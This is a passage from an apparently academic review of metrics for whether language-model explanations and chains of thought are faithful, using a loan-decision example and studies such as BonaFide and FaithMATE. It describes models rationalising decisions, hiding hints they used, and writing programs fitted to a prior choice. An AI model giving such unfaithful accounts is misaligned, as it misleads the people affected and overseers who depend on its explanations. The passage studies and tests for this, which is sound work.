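A tester can check for leakage by changing the postcode in the application and seeing whether the "low income" score moves. She can also replace the scores with the applicants' actual circumstances and see which decisions change, though some changes may come from ordinary mistakes in the scores.

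### Deciding first and writing the program afterwards

Execution shows how a program led to an answer, but not why the model wrote that program. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the translation stage "still opaque". Suppose the bank's model reads the postcode, decides to refuse, and then picks a threshold of 0.30 because 0.40 would mean approval. The program would run exactly as written, but the postcode would not appear in it.

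Today's models usually write a long chain of thought before a program, so researchers can check it for signs that the model solved the problem itself. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) gave three reasoning models puzzles, such as finding a meeting time that suits everyone, and told them to write a program and leave the solving to it. In 85% of 2,000 cases, the models did at least part of the solving in the chain of thought, and in 77% the chain of thought already contained a complete answer.

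Most programs then computed the answer from scratch, but 163 of the 1,791 that ran (9%) took at least part of it from the chain of thought. The table groups these 163 by what they took. Its last column covers cases in which the chain's answer was wrong.

| What the program does | Programs | Correct despite a wrong chain |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the answer from the chain | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Fixes some decisions made in the chain | 88 | 1 of 13 |
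| Searches, but in an order that favours the chain's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searches independently | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

When the answer in the chain was right, all 26 programs that only printed it passed the usual check of a program's output. The classification is less certain than it appears in the table, because a language model judge sorted the programs and Amonkar and colleagues checked its work on only 60 of them. Of the 84 programs classed as independent, 37 repeated the chain's wrong answer. The model may have misread the puzzle in the same way in both the chain and the program, or the judge may have missed a subtler influence.

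The 9% doesn't necessarily apply to loan decisions. A puzzle states all its constraints, so a program that searches for a solution that satisfies all of them leaves little room for rationalisation. The bank's model sets its own threshold and selects which facts to include, so it has far more freedom to fit the program to a decision.

A tester can look for this by changing the postcode in the application and having the model write a new program. If the threshold moves from 0.30 to 0.40, the postcode affected the decision even though it doesn't appear in the program. This applies the counterfactual test to the translation, and two thresholds are easier to compare than two paragraphs. The model may write different programs for the same application, so the tester needs to repeat the comparison many times.

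A developer can also prevent the problem by hiding the details of the case. For two of the puzzle types, Amonkar and colleagues replaced every name, time and place with a placeholder and supplied the real values only when the program ran. The amount of text in which the models solved the puzzle themselves fell by 97%. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, but the interval (−0.5 to 5.9) includes zero. Warnings in the prompt were much less effective.

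In the loan example, the model would have to write its rule without seeing the applicant's income or postcode, so it couldn't tailor the threshold to her. It could still write a rule that is unfair to everyone in some postcode, but that rule would be visible in the code.

### Judgements without a formal version

Placeholders work only where the details of a case separate cleanly from its structure. A loan application might include a letter in which the applicant explains why she missed two payments. A model can't assess this letter without reading it, and the program may then contain a line such as

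```python
explanation_convincing = False
```

If changing this value to `True` reverses the refusal, the tester knows that the decision depended on it. But she doesn't know why the model classified the letter as unconvincing, and the answer would be another free-form explanation. The more a decision relies on such judgements, the more of it is made before the program runs.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists related weaknesses of methods that use solvers. Small translation mistakes can badly change the result, and translating some problems loses information that the solver needs. One remedy is to translate the same problem several times and take the most common answer. Lyu and colleagues did this with 40 programs per question, which raised accuracy on GSM8K from 72.3% to 80.0%. But voting makes the explanation less clear. If 25 of 40 programs refuse the loan, some because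 of the repayments and others because of the missed payments, no single program explains the refusal. Voting also doesn't remove a shared bias, since a postcode that influences most of the translations will also influence the vote.

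## Testing the metrics on explanations of known faithfulness

A researcher can check a faithfulness metric without observing the model's true reasons if she constructs two explanations and knows which is more faithful. Suppose a bank has two versions of its model. One refuses anyone who earns less than 20,000, and the other refuses anyone with two missed payments. Both refuse an applicant who earns 18,000 and has missed two payments. "The income is too low" is the more faithful explanation for the first version, and "there are two missed payments" is the more faithful one for the second. A working metric should score the matching explanation higher in both cases.

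The share of such pairs that a metric gets right is its diagnosticity. Let $F$ be the metric, and let $e_i^+$ and $e_i^-$ be the more and less faithful explanations in pair $i$. Over $n$ pairs,

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[F(e_i^+) > F(e_i^-)\big]$$

If the faithful explanation scores higher in 70 of 100 pairs, lower in 20 and the same in 10, diagnosticity is 0.70. Random scores would give about 0.50.

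### Planting a different reason

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested seven metrics in this way. They edited a model's knowledge to produce two versions that should give the same answer for different reasons. One of their examples asks whether more people today are related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children. They set Khan's number of children to seven in one version and eleven in the other. Both numbers are greater than three, so both versions should answer yes, but an explanation that mentions seven children matches only the first version.

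They used four tasks:

- fact-checking, where the two versions learn different false facts that lead to the same yes-or-no answer
- analogies between cities and countries, where one version learns a false capital and the other keeps the true one
- counting objects of a given type, where the versions learn different things about which entities belong to it
- multi-hop questions, which combine several facts, like the one about Khan

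In the main experiments, the edit was a note at the top of the prompt instructing the model to accept a new fact. The note stayed in place while the metric altered other text. Zaman and Srivastava supplied the explanations instead of having the model write them, so that each one stated the new fact. The table gives diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 7B, then Gemma 2 9B.

| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Multi-hop |
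|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Post-hoc explanations* | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| *Chains of thought* | | | | |
| Cutting short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
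| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Inserting mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Paraphrasing scored above 0.50 in all eight settings, and significantly so in five. Zaman and Srivastava's report that no metric exceeded 0.50 across all models and tasks is therefore true only if it counts just the statistically significant results. No metric scored significantly above 0.50 on the multi-hop questions.

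Many of the scores depend heavily on the model. On the same analogies, CC-SHAP for post-hoc explanations scored 0.345 with Qwen and 0.898 with Gemma. The filler test, which replaces the chain of thought with dots, scored 0.824 on fact-checking with Qwen and 0.280 with Gemma. It scored 0.299 with the instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen, and 0.475 when the original Qwen wrote its own explanations. Scores didn't consistently improve with model size. From the 7- to the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the paraphrasing score rose from 0.741 to 0.936 on counting but fell from 0.711 to 0.396 on analogies.

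These detailed figures may predate the version that Zaman and Srivastava published in November 2025. According to its abstract, filler tokens are the best metric overall, but they average only 0.49 over the eight settings in the table, compared with 0.55 for paraphrasing and 0.56 for CC-SHAP on chains of thought. The abstract still reports that performance varied across tasks and models.

### Ties count as failures

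The scores near zero come largely from the way the formula treats ties. The simulatability and counterfactual-edit results were yes or no here, so both explanations in a pair often got the same result, which the formula counts as a failure. Suppose a useless metric labels each explanation faithful with probability $p$, regardless of its content. It then ranks the faithful one higher with probability $p(1-p)$, which is never more than 0.25, so 0.50 is the wrong baseline for a yes-or-no metric. If each tie counted as half a success, the useless metric would score 0.50 for any $p$.

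The design also makes ties likely for simulatability. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so a reader will usually predict that answer from either one. A related question, such as whether Khan had more than nine children, would separate "seven" from "eleven". The score of 0.01 is therefore weak evidence about simulatability tests that use related questions.

Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes-or-no and continuous scoring for the four tests that edit a chain of thought. Continuous scoring measures how far the probability of the answer moves, and it gave higher diagnosticity in all 16 comparisons. With Qwen on fact-checking, the diagnosticity of the filler-token test rose from 0.008 to 0.824. The researchers conclude that continuous metrics are generally more diagnostic. But continuous scores rarely tie, so diagnosticity would rise even if the scores contained no additional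 information. On counting, the filler-token test rose from 0.047 to 0.432, which is still worse than chance.

### Did the edits change the reasons?

The labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" are correct only if the edits to the models worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked them with perplexity, which is lower for text a model is more likely to produce. The matching explanation should have lower perplexity under the edited model than the other one. This held for nearly all the fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies, probably because the planted capitals conflicted with well-known facts. Some analogy labels may therefore be reversed. Switching all of them would change Qwen's 0.345 to about 0.65 and Gemma's 0.898 to about 0.10, so the wide range for CC-SHAP may reflect the edits as much as the metric.

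Low perplexity doesn't show that the model used the planted fact, either. A note that Khan had seven children lowers the perplexity of any text about seven children. The facts supplied with that question also include a genetic finding about how many men today carry Khan's DNA. A model can use this finding, rather than the number of children, to answer yes. In that case neither explanation is faithful, and there is no reason for a metric to rank one above the other.

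As a further check, Zaman and Srivastava repeated three of the tasks with MEMIT, which changes the model's parameters instead of its prompt. They report correlations of 0.90 to 0.96 between the metrics' scores under the two methods. On fact-checking and counting, the high correlations come mostly from two metrics, simulatability and counterfactual edits, which scored near zero under both methods. Without them, the correlation falls from 0.91 to about −0.37 on fact-checking and from 0.96 to about 0.15 on counting, but stays at about 0.89 on analogies. Filler tokens, the best metric on fact-checking when the prompt was edited, dropped from 0.824 to 0.459 on that task with MEMIT.

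Planting facts works for any wording of an explanation, as long as the researcher can plant the fact it cites, such as the bank's minimum income. Planting a fact doesn't work for an explanation like "I weighed the steady job against the missed payments." For that, she would need one model that she knows weighs the two and another that she knows doesn't.

### Labels from expert readers

People can read any prose, so expert labels appear to cover all the explanations that edits can't test. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts in language-model reasoning label more than 1,000 chains of thought by four models, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. The experts labelled the chains separately, discussed the cases they disagreed on or felt unsure about, and then checked each other's labels. They discarded any case they couldn't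 settle. Their agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.81 to 0.97), but it was measured after these discussions and without the discarded cases.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's real reasoning is unobservable, so the experts looked for visible signs of unfaithfulness, such as skipped steps or a one-sided choice of reasons. Some of these signs are doubtful, because a chain can leave out a step that the model carried out and still be accurate about the steps it includes. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judges also applies, since the procedure gave the experts no access to what the model had done.

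Wrong answers seem to have influenced the labels too. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that the experts labelled 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, against 14% of those with correct answers. They then used the AUROC to compare several signals with the labels. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfaithful chain gets a higher unfaithfulness score than a randomly chosen faithful one, with ties counting as half. It resembles diagnosticity, except that the two chains may concern different questions.

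| Signal | All chains | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is wrong | 0.703 | – | – |
| Removing steps | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| A language model as judge | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

The figures for removing steps cover 633 chains by two open models, and the other figures cover all 1,303 labelled chains. Knowing that an answer was wrong predicted the labels about as well as, or better than, every metric except the judge.

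Removing steps did worse than chance at identifying faithful chains. The test rates a chain as more faithful the more its answer depends on individual steps, but among correct answers, chains that the experts considered faithful depended less on their steps (0.230) than those they considered rationalisations (0.405). Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that really solved the problem can work out a missing step again, whereas a rationalisation no longer supports the answer without it.

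The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may have succeeded because it relies on the same signs as the experts did. If so, its score measures agreement with them about what a faithful chain looks like. The experts' preferences are a less likely explanation for the poor result from removing steps, because Angdembay and colleagues found the same reversal with experimental labels. In those cases, a hint had changed the model's answer and the chain didn't mention it.

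### Tasks whose answers reveal a step

Sometimes the output proves that the model took a certain step. If the bank's model quotes a reference number that appears only in an attached letter, it must have taken the number from that letter. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) built a benchmark called BonaFide from such tasks. It contains 3,066 chains of thought from 10 models on 13 tasks, with automatic labels for whole chains and for single steps.

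One part of the benchmark pairs each question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, and includes only chains that end in that answer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses 1,016 of these chains, on factual, expert-level and medical questions. The hints include a user's opinion, an error message and information that the model wasn't authorised to see. A model that gives the suggested wrong answer very probably used the hint, although it could occasionally have made the same mistake without it. Of the 1,016 chains, 87.5% count as unfaithful.

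Most metrics performed close to chance on BonaFide, were biased towards one of the two verdicts and got worse on longer chains. The best metric for whole chains had an AUROC of 0.70, and a different one did best on single steps, with 0.59. Neither kept its advantage in other settings. These results are stronger evidence against the metrics than the expert labels are, because they don't depend on whether a chain looks honest.

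But these tasks cover much less of what prose can say. When a model gives a wrong answer that was suggested to it, this can prove that it used the hint. Many different processes could end in an ordinary refusal, so the refusal doesn't prove that the model compared the income with the repayments. The labels for hints also treat an omission as unfaithfulness. Zaman and Srivastava reject this in their later work on hints and advise combining hint tests with mediation analysis and edits to the chain. Several of the edits they recommend had scored close to or below chance in their own test of the metrics.

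Constructed cases can also differ from the ones that people want to detect. An easy way to make unfaithful chains is to tell a model to choose its answer first and then justify it. Angdembay and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recognise such chains from the models' activations, but the classifiers didn't transfer to chains that experts had labelled unfaithful. Classifiers trained on unmentioned hints sometimes did, depending on the model and the source of the questions. A metric could therefore do well on instructed rationalisations but fail on natural ones.

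### Training on one metric and measuring the others

If two metrics measure the same thing, training a model to do better on one should also improve the other. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, tested this with a procedure called FaithMATE:

1. A model writes several chains of thought for each question.
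2. One metric scores them, and the procedure picks the highest- and lowest-scoring chain.
3. Training makes the model more likely to write chains like the best one. One version uses only the best chains, and another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), also steers the model away from the worst.
4. The researchers measure the trained model on the other metrics.

The transfer from metric $f_i$ to metric $f_j$ is the change in $f_j$ after training on $f_i$. With $c$ for the chains before training and $c'$ for those after it,

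$$\delta(f_i, f_j) = f_j(c') - f_j(c)$$

They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (school science) and LogiQA (logic). Four of the six metrics edit the chain of thought by cutting it short, inserting mistakes, replacing it with filler or paraphrasing it. The fifth makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind each step, and the sixth is CC-SHAP, which was too slow to train on. They left out planted hints because Young had found that the results depend on how a tester recognises an acknowledgement of the hint.

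| Trained on | Measured on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of edit | Another kind of edit, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 |
| One kind of edit | Another kind of edit, LogiQA | 51 of 72 |
| One kind of edit | Unlearning, both datasets | 40 of 48 |
| Unlearning | Edits and CC-SHAP, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 |
| Unlearning | Edits and CC-SHAP, LogiQA | 23 of 25 |

If the metrics had nothing in common, about half of the cases would improve by chance. On OpenBookQA, transfer between different edits was only moderately more frequent than this. Training on unlearning transferred most consistently. But the improvements were small, averaging 0.020 across all metrics for DPO and 0.013 for training on the best chains alone.

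Training on inserted mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases. A model scores well on the other three edits by changing its answer and on paraphrasing by keeping it, so Sun and colleagues suspect a tension between paraphrasing and the other edits. The count alone is weak evidence, because a fair coin would give at least 8 heads in 12 throws about 19% of the time.

Sun and colleagues conclude that faithfulness isn't a single objective, and that the edit-based metrics capture related but distinct properties. They don't claim that any of the metrics is valid. Some of the shared gains may not be gains in faithfulness. Asked for a good way to improve health, one model chose a spa trip, but its reasoning argued that a spa trip might not improve general health. After training, the reasoning linked the trip to the benefits of rest. Sun and colleagues attribute most of the shared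 gains to a better fit between reasoning and answer. Reasoning that supports the answer is easier to follow, but it isn't necessarily a better description of how the model chose that answer.

### One property or several?

Metrics can also disagree because they measure the same property badly. Suppose two metrics would correlate perfectly if neither contained random error. Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be their reliabilities, meaning how strongly each metric's scores correlate with its own scores when a tester repeats the measurement. The correlation that she observes between the two metrics is

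$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

With reliabilities of 0.3, two measures of the same property would correlate at only 0.3. The partial transfer in FaithMATE is also compatible with the metrics being noisy measures of one property, because a noisy metric often picks the wrong chain as the best one. For Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA, training on the filler metric raised the score for cutting chains short from 0.121 to 0.167, while training on the cutting-short metric itself raised it only to 0.148. That would be surprising if the two metrics measured separate properties, but not if both measured the same property and filler did so with less noise.

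Young goes further and concludes from the disagreement between three classifiers of hint acknowledgements that faithfulness isn't an objective, measurable property of a model. This doesn't follow, since two faulty thermometers can disagree about the temperature of the same room. The classifiers also applied different standards.

Random error can't explain all the low scores, though, because it pulls a valid metric's diagnosticity towards 0.50 but not below it. Filler tokens scored 0.280 with Gemma on fact-checking, where the edits seemed reliable, and removing steps scored 0.349 against the expert labels. Scores this low must have a systematic cause. One candidate is how easily a model can reconstruct missing text, which depends on the model's ability and the question as well as on the explanation.

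Another is a general readiness to change the answer. Sun and colleagues merged pairs of trained models by adding together the changes that training had made to their parameters. The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B on OpenBookQA. Higher scores are better in the first three columns, and the ideal score for paraphrasing is zero.

| Model | Cutting short | Mistakes | Filler | Paraphrasing |
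|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Trained on cutting short | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Trained on filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| The two merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

All six merged models did better than the original on the first three tests and worse on paraphrasing. One would expect this pattern if merging had mainly made the models more sensitive to any change in their reasoning chains. Le and colleagues' measure, which subtracts the answers that change after harmless edits, would help to distinguish this sensitivity from real use of the reasons.

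Some of the disagreement also comes from the difference between causal and explanatory faithfulness. A rationalisation can strongly affect the answer and still hide the reason for it, so a metric can measure one kind of faithfulness accurately and fail to measure the other. I therefore think faithfulness includes at least these two properties. It is much less clear whether the various edits to a chain measure further properties, because noise and the models' tendency to change their answers could account for most of what FaithMATE found.

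In experiments by Dhaini and colleagues, switching between two faithfulness metrics changed which explanations were used as examples in a prompt and how much those examples improved the model's accuracy. Two metrics may disagree because of noise or because they measure different things. To find out which, a researcher could run each metric several times on the same explanations of known faithfulness. If each metric gave similar results across runs but the two still disagreed, noise would be an unlikely cause.
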